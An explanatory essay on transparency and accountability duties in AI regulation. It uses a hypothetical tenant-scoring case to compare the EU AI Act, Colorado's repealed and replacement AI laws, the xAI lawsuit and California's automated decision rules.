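# Transparency and accountability as the starting point for AI regulation: what each requires and where they conflict

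## What transparency and accountability mean, and who owes them

People demand transparency and accountability from organisations that use artificial intelligence to make decisions about others, such as who gets a flat, a loan or a benefit and on what terms. Transparency means making information about a system or a decision available to someone who can use it. Accountability means that an organisation must justify its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An organisation can meet one demand in full and fail the other, although the two words are often used as synonyms in everyday speech. Laws in the European Union and some US states now impose both kinds of duty.

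In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to rent a flat. The landlord's software uses her rental history and credit score to give her a risk score of 82 out of 100. Any applicant who scores 70 or more must pay double the usual deposit.

The tenant first needs to know that software scored her. Otherwise she will assume the doubled deposit is normal for the flat. She also needs to see the data behind the score, because she may be the only person who can tell at a glance that a missed payment in the file belongs to somebody else. The source code probably wouldn't help her, but she does need to know whom to contact to report an error.

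The landlord needs to know what a score of 82 means. It might be an 82 per cent chance of missed rent, or it might be a ranking, which would mean only that most earlier applicants looked safer. The landlord should also have a reason for choosing 70 as the cutoff or, if 70 was the default, should have asked the developer for one.

The developer needs to know how the landlord uses the score, because testing the tool for picking out applications that deserve a second look does not show whether it works for setting deposits.

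A regulator needs the scores and deposits of many applicants, and probably the data the developer used to build the software, to see whether the threshold disadvantages some groups more than others. A court hearing the woman's claim needs to know what data the software received that day, which version was running, what the landlord's staff did after seeing the score of 82, and what the law allowed them to do.

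### Deployer, developer and affected person

The landlord in this story is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The company that built the software is the developer, which the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls a "provider". Under the Act's definitions, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer can fairly easily become a provider too. An organisation counts as a provider if it has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name, even if it writes no code, so a landlord that commissioned its own scoring tool could hold both roles. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers.

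The applicant is the affected person, meaning someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI system, whether or not she uses the system herself. The Act's list of definitions uses the term "affected persons" but does not define it. The applicant did not choose the software, has no contract with the developer and may never learn its name.

The deployer made the decision, so it is the obvious organisation to answer for it, but the developer has much of the information needed for a good answer. Under Recital 72 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, developers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work and evaluate them. High-risk systems are those in uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, on which the Act places extra duties. Governments depend on suppliers too. Das, Tessono and colleagues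 (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in the Canadian government's first federal AI register and found that outside vendors had developed 38.1 per cent of them. Federal institutions had built another 43.3 per cent in-house, which makes them both developer and deployer of those systems.

### Transparency: what, to whom and for what use

Calls for transparency often address only what an organisation should disclose, which leaves out the audience, as Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?*. An organisation can share all its documentation, procedures and code and still not be transparent if the people who matter cannot understand them. So any disclosure duty needs to specify what the organisation discloses, to whom, and for what use. In the rental case, the answers take four forms.

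| Form | What it contains | Who receives it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The fact that an AI system is or will be in use | The applicant | Ask questions, supply missing facts, look for another flat |
| Explanation | Why this applicant scored 82 and why that doubled her deposit | The applicant, or an adviser helping her | Spot a wrong input, contest the result |
| Documentation | What the system is for, how the developer built and tested it, where it fails | The landlord, and a regulator on request | Decide whether to use the score, and for what |
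| Access for inspectors | Records, databases, training and test data, sometimes the code | A regulator or another authorised examiner | Check what the landlord and the developer have told everyone else |

Legal texts tend to use "transparency" for several different duties. In the passage quoted in the commentary *Transparency Obligations*, Recital 27 of the AI Act uses the word to cover traceability, explainability, telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers about the system's limits, and informing affected persons about their rights. The recital lists accountability separately, as another of its seven principles.

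The difference between an explanation and an inspection matters most when somebody has a reason to mislead. Busuioc and colleagues (2023), in *Reclaiming transparency*, object that whoever supplies an explanation decides what outsiders see, and that no outsider checks whether it is accurate. Suppose the landlord tells the applicant that her credit score caused the 82. She has no way to check this, but an inspector with access to the software could, by rerunning it on her file.

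Inspectors can also see things that a company would never publish. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, uses legal scholar Frank Pasquale's term "qualified transparency" for giving a trusted body full access while requiring it to keep what it sees confidential. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems. It lets national market surveillance authorities demand the developer's documentation and its training, validation and testing data sets, but requires them to protect trade secrets, including source code. General EU product law also lets them inspect premises unannounced. Söderlund thinks the mechanism is sound in principle but is less sure about practice, since developers themselves assess most high-risk systems before putting them on the market and the national authorities have a lot to monitor.

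### Written rules, learned models and three kinds of opacity

The rental software contains a written rule and a learned model, which pose different problems. The written rule is "A score of 70 or more doubles the deposit." A person chose it, anyone can read it, and a critic can argue that 70 is too low. This woman's score of 82 came from the learned model, and nobody wrote down a reason for it. To build such a model, the developer feeds a training program the records of past tenants, including which of them fell behind on the rent. The program adjusts numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit those past results as closely as possible. The model then applies those parameters to new applicants. If the model is only a weighted sum of two inputs, a patient reader can still follow how it adds points for each late payment and subtracts points for good credit. If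 it has hundreds of inputs and millions of interacting parameters, the same reader could see every number and still not know why this woman got an 82.

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons a system may be opaque. A company or state may deliberately keep the system's workings secret. Most people lack the technical literacy to read code or statistics. The model itself may also be too complex for even experts with full access to understand.

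The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A legal power to inspect can overcome secrecy, and even very simple software may need it. Söderlund points out that a plain decision tree is a black box to anyone its owner hides it from, and the landlord's two-input score could be opaque for that reason alone. Expert help makes up for a lack of technical literacy. Neither inspection nor expert help does much about complexity. Researchers have developed methods of explaining complex models, but those methods have limits too.

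Real cases don't always fit Burrell's list neatly. Kemper and Kolkman quote a developer of Pensim2, a British pensions model, who worked with its spreadsheets and knew how it applied its parameters but had "no idea" how anyone had arrived at them. The developer had access and skill, and the formulas were apparently ordinary regressions. The problem looks more like lost knowledge than like anything on the list, and better documentation might have prevented it.

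Opening up a system therefore does not guarantee that anyone will understand it, still less control it, which takes more than information. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

### Accountability as a relationship

The most useful definition of accountability comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. Each part of this definition has a counterpart in the rental case.

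The landlord is the actor, and the forum might be a court, a housing regulator or a tenancy tribunal. The applicant alone is a weak forum, because she can ask questions and complain but cannot make the landlord return the money. The explanation the landlord owes her provides transparency, but it leads to accountability only if she can take it to someone with more power.

The landlord must also be obliged to answer applicants. A landlord that answers their emails out of courtesy, and could stop at any time, is not accountable to them.

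The landlord must then justify its conduct as well as explain it. "Her score was 82 and our limit is 70" explains the doubled deposit but doesn't justify it. To justify it, the landlord would have to show, for example, that tenants who score above 70 miss the rent more often than others, and by enough to warrant a second deposit. The landlord chose to use the score this way, so blaming the software doesn't meet this duty.

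The forum must be able to ask where the 70 came from, demand the records and reject a vague reply. It then judges, and may well find in the landlord's favour; Bovens notes that forums often approve of what they examine. If it doesn't, the landlord may have to refund the deposit, pay damages or a fine, or put up with bad publicity.

Scholars disagree about whether that last element belongs in the definition. Some would say that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it an organisation merely supplies information. The sanctions need not actually follow, so a landlord whom a court clears was still accountable. The forum also need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but a parliament may take it up and put pressure on the minister.

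Bovens had European public institutions in mind, so his definition needs some care when applied to a private business. A minister faces parliament, auditors, courts and the press more or less automatically, while a landlord faces only the courts and any other forums a legislature has created. The accountability of private deployers therefore depends a good deal on whether a statute names a forum and gives it powers.

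Outsiders also struggle to work out who contributed what to a result, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The landlord may blame the developer, the developer may blame a credit bureau for an error in the file, and the bureau may reply that it never told anyone to double a deposit. Within a single organisation, courts and regulators often hold the organisation as a whole responsible, without asking which employee did what. The applicant then doesn't have to find the individual letting agent involved, but this doesn't settle which of the three companies should answer to her. Putting the duty on the deployer, here the landlord, settles that question but makes the landlord answer for some things it cannot see.

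### One without the other

If the landlord published the model, the training data, the threshold and, with the applicant's consent, her file, she could learn everything about the decision. But if no court or regulator had any power over deposits, she would still have to pay a double deposit.

A milder case is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers made it open-source so that anyone could examine it. According to Kemper and Kolkman, the developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that people had become less inclined to contest the results because the model was open. These are developers' impressions of one model. Nobody's home depended on it, and people were free to object, though most did not. Still, the openness seems to have increased trust without any scrutiny to justify it, which is worse than having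 no effect.

The Canadian register comes closer to decisions about individuals. One entry covers a name-matching tool that the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, and Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the entry about how officers review the flags. They call the general result "visibility without contestability". The register shows how little a published inventory offers a traveller who wants to dispute a flag, but it is not evidence that full disclosure fails, because the entries leave out so much.

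The reverse case, accountability with little transparency towards the people affected, occurred in Italy. Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group, manages its couriers through an app. The Italian data protection authority opened a case on its own initiative and sent in a specialised unit of the financial police. The inspectors visited on four days between December 2022 and March 2023 to obtain information and documents and to access databases, and returned for two days in July 2023 after someone filed a report (Garante Privacy, 2024). The authority had this access, but the couriers did not. It fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers (Eurofound, *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*). One violation was that, in its standard message to couriers whose accounts it had blocked, the company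 did not tell them they could contest the decision.

The case has all of Bovens's elements, from the obligation to answer to the consequences, even though the couriers had not known what was happening. It is unclear whether the fine will change the company's behaviour, since the authority, Garante Privacy, had already fined Foodinho in 2021. In its summary of that order, it listed among other failings that the company had not told riders how it really processed their location data.

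Closed inspections also require outsiders to trust the inspector. Söderlund retells Pasquale's example of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigated whether Google had manipulated search results to favour its own services. The FTC closed the matter before it reached a court, despite an internal recommendation to sue, and gave the public a short statement that the changes to the algorithm could plausibly count as improvements. In Europe, similar allegations ended in 2017 with a fine of €2.42 billion. The two authorities applied different laws, so the European fine doesn't prove the American decision wrong, but the FTC had published too little of its reasoning for outsiders to check it.

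## Why lawmakers start with these duties, and the case against stopping there

A legislature worried about the landlord's scoring software could ban it, license it, make the landlord test it for unfairness, or make the landlord pay for any harm it does. Several legislatures have instead started by making the landlord tell people about the software. Colorado, the clearest example, repealed a broader law before it took effect and replaced it with one based on notice, explanation, correction and human review.

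### The arguments for starting here

People cannot contest a decision made by software they do not know about. A rental applicant whose file includes someone else's missed payment can report the error only if somebody tells her the file exists.

This is true, but it supports a narrower duty than the one many laws begin with. Once the score has cost her money, it helps her to learn which facts went into it. Hearing beforehand that the landlord uses scoring software helps much less, because she has nothing to contest yet and, in a town with few flats, nowhere else to go. Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, lets a landlord give this advance notice through a prominent public posting or a link. Knowing the facts behind her score also won't reveal every error. If her file is accurate but the model scores everyone with a short rental history too low, she will check the file, find nothing wrong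 and pay the extra money.

Another argument for these duties is that people need evidence to use the laws already on the books. Discrimination and consumer protection law already forbid much of what people fear from scoring software, but a claimant has to show that it happened. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), James Coleman, president of Colorado's Senate and a sponsor of the new law, said he applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing. Two weeks later he applied for the same job as James and got it. He could see the pattern only because he had applied under both names, and an applicant scored by a model can rarely make that kind of comparison.

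Colorado's new law leaves the older laws in force. A deployer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by showing that it complied with the new law or that it used software. Deployers must keep records for three years, but only those needed to show that they complied with the new law, for instance by sending the notices and carrying out the reviews. A claim that a score disadvantages some group usually rests on how the whole group fared, and the act doesn't require the landlord to count results by race or sex. The applicant would probably have to sue first and then ask the court for the other applicants' scores. If the purpose is to make existing law work, group statistics matter at least as much as a letter to each individual.

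Regulators need information too. An agency that does not know which tools landlords use, or how those tools fail, will write poor technical standards for them, so it makes sense to collect information first and set standards later. But this justifies only disclosure that reaches the regulator. Colorado's earlier act would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, as the legal news site JURIST explains in *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The new act has no such duty. Its notices go to applicants and its documentation goes to deployers, and the attorney general sees either only by asking or when somebody complains. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year to legislators on the number of cases brought and of chances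 given to fix a violation, but those counts will reveal very little about tenant scoring.

Legislators are probably swayed most by the argument that disclosure is cheap and fits many technologies. A rule about a scoring model's design may become outdated when developers change the design. Colorado's definition covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person, so it applies to a two-input scorecard as well as to a large language model. Because the definition is so broad, legislators had to exclude 14 technologies, from calculators to web hosting, and then limit the act to outputs that "materially influence" a decision. Businesses and the attorney general are now arguing over what that phrase means.

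The state's own costs are low. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The cost to deployers is much less clear. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that the attorney general's department had published no quantitative analysis of that cost. Crenshaw called some draft requirements operationally infeasible and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Technology and banking groups also objected to the tight timetable at a hearing on 26 October 2026, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

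The complaint about costs is plausible, even though a lobby has every reason to stress them. Posting a notice costs next to nothing, but describing the software's role in each refusal and training someone to reconsider refusals take staff time. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's comparable rules exempt businesses below certain revenue and data thresholds, whereas Colorado's apply to organisations of any size, including non-profits. A landlord with six flats therefore has the same duties as a national chain. Disclosure probably costs such a landlord less than the risk programme it replaced would have, but it may not be cheap.

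### Colorado's first law and its replacement

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute. It applied to AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record for *xAI v. Weiser*, its core requirement was reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination against protected groups. The statute also required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and disclosures, with a civil penalty of $20,000 per violation. The landlord would have had to examine how the score might affect different groups of applicants, whether or not anyone had complained.

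When Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he said that it created a "complex compliance regime" and that the legislature should amend it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). He then set up a working group to propose revisions. The legislature meanwhile moved the starting date from February to June 2026, according to the trade publication HR Dive (2026). Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original act took effect. The replacement applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

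| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law continues |
| Checking the system | Risk programme and impact assessments | None required |
| Telling the attorney general | Developers, within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None required |
| Notice and explanation for the affected person | Yes | Yes |
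| Correction of data and human review | Yes | Yes, with review only where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general alone | Attorney general alone |

The 2024 act already gave affected people notices, reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. In the 2026 act, often described as a turn towards transparency, the legislature kept a version of those duties and removed most of the others.

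It did add rules on liability. In a discrimination case, a court must now divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share in the violation. A contract term is generally void if it makes one of them cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory conduct. The developer of the rental score therefore cannot use a contract to make the landlord pay for a biased model. These rules partly address the problem of many hands, and they have little to do with disclosure.

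Officials mostly cited burden as the reason for the change. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive", that he was perhaps a little ahead of his time, and that he had never aimed to hurt AI. Industry had pushed back hard for two years, and one company had gone to court. None of this is evidence that a duty of care fails to protect people, since the duty never took effect. Colorado's experience shows what a legislature could agree on under pressure, but not which of the two acts would have served renters better.

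The case against the new act is that it may do little for the applicant. She can ask the landlord to correct the missed payment, but the act does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The score of 82 may therefore stand unless a human reviewer reconsiders the decision, and the landlord must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Her doubled deposit might not count as an adverse outcome, because worse terms count only if they are reasonably likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or otherwise fundamentally alter her access to the flat. A landlord could argue that a tenant who managed to pay the deposit had access all along.

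The 2024 act would also have required someone to ask whether the score was fair to applicants as a group. Now that question may never come up unless someone complains, and the person best placed to complain has seen only her own file.

Consumer groups have tried to use the attorney general's rules to regain some of what was lost. In October 2026, EPIC, a US privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, made a more specific proposal in a filed comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill argued that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision before they can challenge it, so an invitation to appeal is not enough. Thornhill asked for reasons specific to the decision and for records of what the human reviewer considered.

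The rules came late. Colorado's attorney general filed a draft on 11 August, took comments until 26 October and had to adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

### The xAI lawsuit

xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. In its complaint, xAI (2026) called the 2024 act "decidedly not an anti-discrimination law". It argued that the act violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by forbidding developers to produce speech the state disliked and forcing them to conform to official views on contested subjects. The company also argued that Colorado was regulating commerce beyond its borders.

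Two weeks later the US Justice Department moved to join the case with its own complaint, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes. The department was acting on a wider policy. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that President Trump had ordered it in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

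Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. The order bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block the law.

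The order also covers the replacement act, because it extends the pause to "any legislation replacing or amending SB24-205" from the same session, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm calculated that xAI had until 11 June to file a new request. In early October, Auton AI News reported that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended (Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

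If the pause is still in place on 1 January, the landlord will have a legal duty to explain the doubled deposit, but nobody will be able to enforce it. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the applicant has no right to sue under it. In Bovens's terms, the landlord would have an obligation to answer but no forum able to hold them to it. The scope of the pause is not entirely clear. Jenner & Block describe an agreement not to enforce the 2024 act against xAI, but the quoted part of the order does not limit the pause to xAI. A careful landlord would comply anyway, since the attorney general could pursue any violation that continued after the pause ended.

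The new act gives xAI less to attack because the legislature removed the duty that xAI had challenged on free-speech grounds, which xAI read as controlling what a developer's system may say. A requirement to state plain facts about a service can also raise a free-speech problem, but American courts have generally reviewed such requirements less strictly since a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to prefer disclosure regardless of how well it protects anyone. The political dispute has moved more slowly than the law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that a federal proposal in July 2026 still singled out the Colorado act that the state had repealed two months before.

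### The European timetable

The European Union also put some transparency duties first, but it postponed its heavier rules instead of repealing them. The AI Act requires risk management, testing, good data and human oversight for high-risk systems, and most of those duties were due to start in August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 moved them to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026.

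The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards developers were supposed to follow were not ready. This is decent evidence that regulators need time to learn. A developer can hardly prove that its testing is adequate before anyone has settled what adequate testing is, but it can already tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.

That example also shows how little the order in which the EU introduced its rules helps someone like the rental applicant. Article 50, which came first, mainly covers chatbots, artificially generated or altered media, and systems that read emotions or sort people by their physical features. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, and with them much of the transparency about decisions, including an employer's duty to tell a job applicant that a high-risk system is helping to assess her. Until those rules apply, she must rely on data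 protection law, under which the Italian authority fined Foodinho.

### The case against relying on disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have made the broadest attack on regulation by disclosure, drawing on decades of rules about loans, medical consent and consumer contracts. They argue that legislators constantly require disclosure and that it mostly fails. It works only if the legislator picks the right facts, the company states them well, and the reader notices them, understands them and acts on them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Ben-Shahar and Schneider as concluding that most people find the flood of information neither comprehensible nor useful.

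The number of notices is a large part of the problem. A rental applicant would receive a notice about scoring software along with a lease, a credit-check consent form and, in an older American building, a federal leaflet about lead paint. Each notice looks harmless because the legislature requiring it considers it alone. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that lawmakers keep requiring disclosure despite its failures because it seems to cost the government almost nothing and few people oppose it. Colorado fits that account quite well. The broader act met two years of resistance, while the narrower one passed both houses by overwhelming majorities.

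Ananny and Crawford object that seeing a system is not the same as being able to govern it, which would apply even if everyone read and understood the notice. Disclosure that gives people no power to act may even do harm, because people who see that their objections change nothing learn not to object. Disclosure also leaves the person with the least time and the weakest position to find, interpret and act on the information.

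Shen and colleagues wrote about the rules that make developers of generative AI describe their training data, but the three gaps they identify are useful here too. One is the specification gap, in which a law announces a goal but requires disclosures that cannot achieve it. California, for example, makes developers state whether their training data include personal information, but a woman who wants to find out whether her own data are included would need some way to query the data set.

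The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone can check. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so a tester who sees only its answers may be unable to tell whether the text was in the training data. Questioning a model also cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. According to the paper, the push to verify such statements may have to come from insiders, such as data workers and vendors, or from consumers who know that a statement is false. The last is the impact gap, where an accurate disclosure changes neither the company's conduct nor the public's understanding.

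Colorado's act arguably has all three gaps. Its predecessor was meant to prevent discrimination, but the facts the current act requires describe the software's part in one decision, and they will seldom reveal discrimination. Enforcement is difficult because an applicant cannot tell a landlord that uses scoring software without saying so from one that has none. The worst violations are therefore the least likely to produce complaints, and a state with 0.4 of a post for the work will not find many of them by itself. The act may also have little impact, because nothing obliges the landlord to reconsider the threshold of 70, however many tenants ask about it.

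### When disclosure has changed conduct

Defenders of disclosure can accept much of this record. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies and found that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive, and Shen and colleagues cite them mainly as a warning. But Fung, Graham and Weil also tried to explain why some policies succeed. On their account, disclosure changes conduct when people get information they can use at the moment they are already making a choice, and when the company notices the changed choices and responds. The policy must also keep up as companies find loopholes.

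Disclosure advocates' best-known example is the letter grade that Los Angeles County has made restaurants display since 1998. Diners who see a C at the door can eat elsewhere, so a poor grade soon loses the owner business. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20 per cent, and this finding made the grades a standard argument for disclosure.

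That result has not held up well. Daniel Ho, one of Shen's co-authors, re-examined it in 2019 with Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, making the earlier years unusually bad, and nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same fall. The grades may still have made restaurants cleaner. But even in this favourite example, the effect on illness, the outcome that matters most, is uncertain, so it is not safe to assume that a notice about software will change what landlords do.

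The conditions that Fung, Graham and Weil describe are still a good test of particular duties. An advance notice fails the test in most rental markets, because the applicant has no easy alternative and can't tell from the notice whether the score is reliable. An explanation after an adverse outcome does better. It concerns one decision and can show the applicant that she needs to correct her file. It also arrives when she has just lost money, whereas most of the disclosures that Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise reach people who have no problem yet.

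These letters can also be useful even if some recipients don't read them. A tenants' adviser who sees fifty from the same landlord may notice a pattern that no single tenant could. These expectations are reasonable, but they will remain untested until Colorado's duties have been in effect for some time.

Defenders also answer Ananny and Crawford that powerless people need more power, not less information. In their view, a legislature can begin with notices and add duties once it knows more. This is fair in principle, but it assumes that the first step leads to a second. In Colorado, the legislature instead started with stronger duties, then removed them and kept disclosure. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute describes a related danger, "transparency-washing", in which disclosure creates an illusion of substantial change that suits large technology companies. A baseline is easier to defend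 if the statute also specifies who will review it, when, and on what evidence.

### Other places to start

Defenders often add that every alternative needs transparency anyway. This is partly true, but the alternatives need different information, and most of it doesn't need to reach the affected person.

| Starting point | What it would mean for the landlord | Information it depends on | Who must have it |
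|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps to prevent unfair results | Tests, results by group, the developer's warnings, normal practice elsewhere | The landlord, later a court |
| Strict liability | Pay for harm even if careful | Proof that the score caused a loss, and how large the loss was | The applicant and a court |
| Prior approval | Use only a tool that an agency has cleared | Test data, intended use, later reports of errors | The agency |
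| Ban | Do not use the tool at all | A clear definition, and some way to discover hidden use | Inspectors, insiders |

A duty of care, as in Colorado's 2024 act, suits a field where nobody can list the right precautions in advance. But the duty is vague, so a landlord using an AI model may not learn what "reasonable" care meant until a court decides. The landlord also cannot use a model carefully without knowing about it, so the duty depends heavily on what the developer discloses. The impact assessments in the 2024 act added paperwork, but they would also have provided the evidence of whether a deployer had taken care. If a legislature kept the duty and dropped the assessments, courts would have to reconstruct events from whatever records survived.

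Strict liability would spare the applicant from proving that anyone was careless. It would also give the landlord a reason to investigate the score without a statute prescribing how, because each bad result would cost it money. She would still have to know that the score existed and show that it caused her loss, which may be hard when even experts cannot follow the model. The EU's revised product liability law, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, therefore lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence. That law covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not an unfair deposit. Strict liability works best where a loss is large and easy to price, so it would do less for a job applicant who lost a one-in-forty chance of an offer.

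Prior approval could stop a bad score before it reached anyone, which none of the other information-based approaches can guarantee. It also requires the most from the regulator. Before approving a tenant score, an agency would have to decide how accurate it must be, and for which groups. The lack of such standards delayed the European rules. The agency would also need reports from landlords after approval, since a model that works on one city's tenants may fail on another's. American regulators already work this way for many medical devices, and Colorado exempts devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration from most of its act.

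Bans require the least knowledge of how a system works. The AI Act prohibits most systems that infer workers' emotions on the job, and a regulator can forbid such a system without understanding its model. A ban makes sense when no explanation could make the use acceptable. Few people would say that of every tenant score, and if all of them were banned, landlords would go back to relying on their own hunches, which is where Coleman's story came from. To enforce a ban, regulators also have to find systems that their owners now have good reason to hide.

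Strict liability is the only approach that relies mainly on the affected person to bring the information forward. The other approaches depend on the developer documenting the system, the deployer keeping records and an inspector being able to demand both. The claim that every approach needs transparency therefore strongly supports those three duties, but gives much weaker support to the public notice, the duty legislatures find easiest to pass.

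## What people must be told before and after a decision

The landlord owes the rental applicant a notice or an explanation only if the scoring software played a large enough part in setting her deposit. Laws on automated decisions need some such threshold because landlords would otherwise have to write to every tenant about trivial uses of software. Colorado's and California's duties both begin on 1 January 2027, but their thresholds differ. Whether either threshold is met depends heavily on what the landlord's employee did after seeing the score.

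### How large a part the software must play

In California, software counts as automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan lists three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, must weigh it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to decide differently as a result. If a landlord's employee meets all three conditions when reviewing a rental application, the ADMT rules do not apply to that decision.

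Colorado's act sets a lower threshold, applying when an output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring people or narrowing the options. The act may still apply when an employee with full authority makes the decision.

Businesses and regulators have argued mostly about how little an AI output must affect a decision to be exempt. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes two tests. One would have exempted an output only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental, however much other factors mattered. The other exempts an output that is not a "substantial factor", which a deployer might show by pointing to independent information that played a significantly larger role.

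Suppose the employee phones two of the applicant's former landlords, reads her bank statements and gives the score about a fifth of the weight. The score would not be exempt under the "trivial" test but might well be under the "substantial factor" test. The choice of test would determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools fell under the law at all, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. Crenshaw notes with approval that the department chose the "substantial factor" test in the interim draft of 6 October.

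Both versions included a presumption against the deployer. In the August wording, the department would presume material influence if a score concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The deployer could rebut this with evidence of an independent review. Crenshaw objected that the presumption treats correlation as causation, because it also covers a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. The objection is logically correct, but only the landlord knows what its employee looked at, so it is reasonable to make the landlord produce the evidence.

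Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but that they were not yet formally final in early December. The numbering changed between drafts, so a rule number from August may now refer to something else. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption covers a score "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". The rules now list a decision that went against the score as evidence a deployer can use to rebut the presumption. If the presumption no longer requires the score and the outcome to agree, it is wider than the one Crenshaw opposed.

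To rebut the presumption, an employer must show that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. In one of the adopted examples, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut it.

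The two thresholds give these results for the rental score:

| What the employee does | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks; the software doubles the deposit | No human involvement, so the software is ADMT | Material influence |
| Glances at the 82 and doubles the deposit | No analysis, so the software is still ADMT | Presumed material influence, with nothing to rebut it |
| Understands the score, studies the whole file and can waive the extra deposit | Human involvement, so the rules do not apply | Presumed material influence, but the landlord can probably rebut it with evidence |

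A glance therefore doesn't exempt the landlord from either state's rules. California's rules probably wouldn't help this applicant, because they cover only the "provision or denial" of housing and other services, and she was offered the flat on worse terms. It is also uncertain whether the doubled deposit counts as an adverse outcome in Colorado. The state's August draft uses higher deposits as examples, which suggests that the attorney general thinks they can count. The examples don't settle the question, though, because the draft leaves each deployer to work out whether it owes a disclosure.

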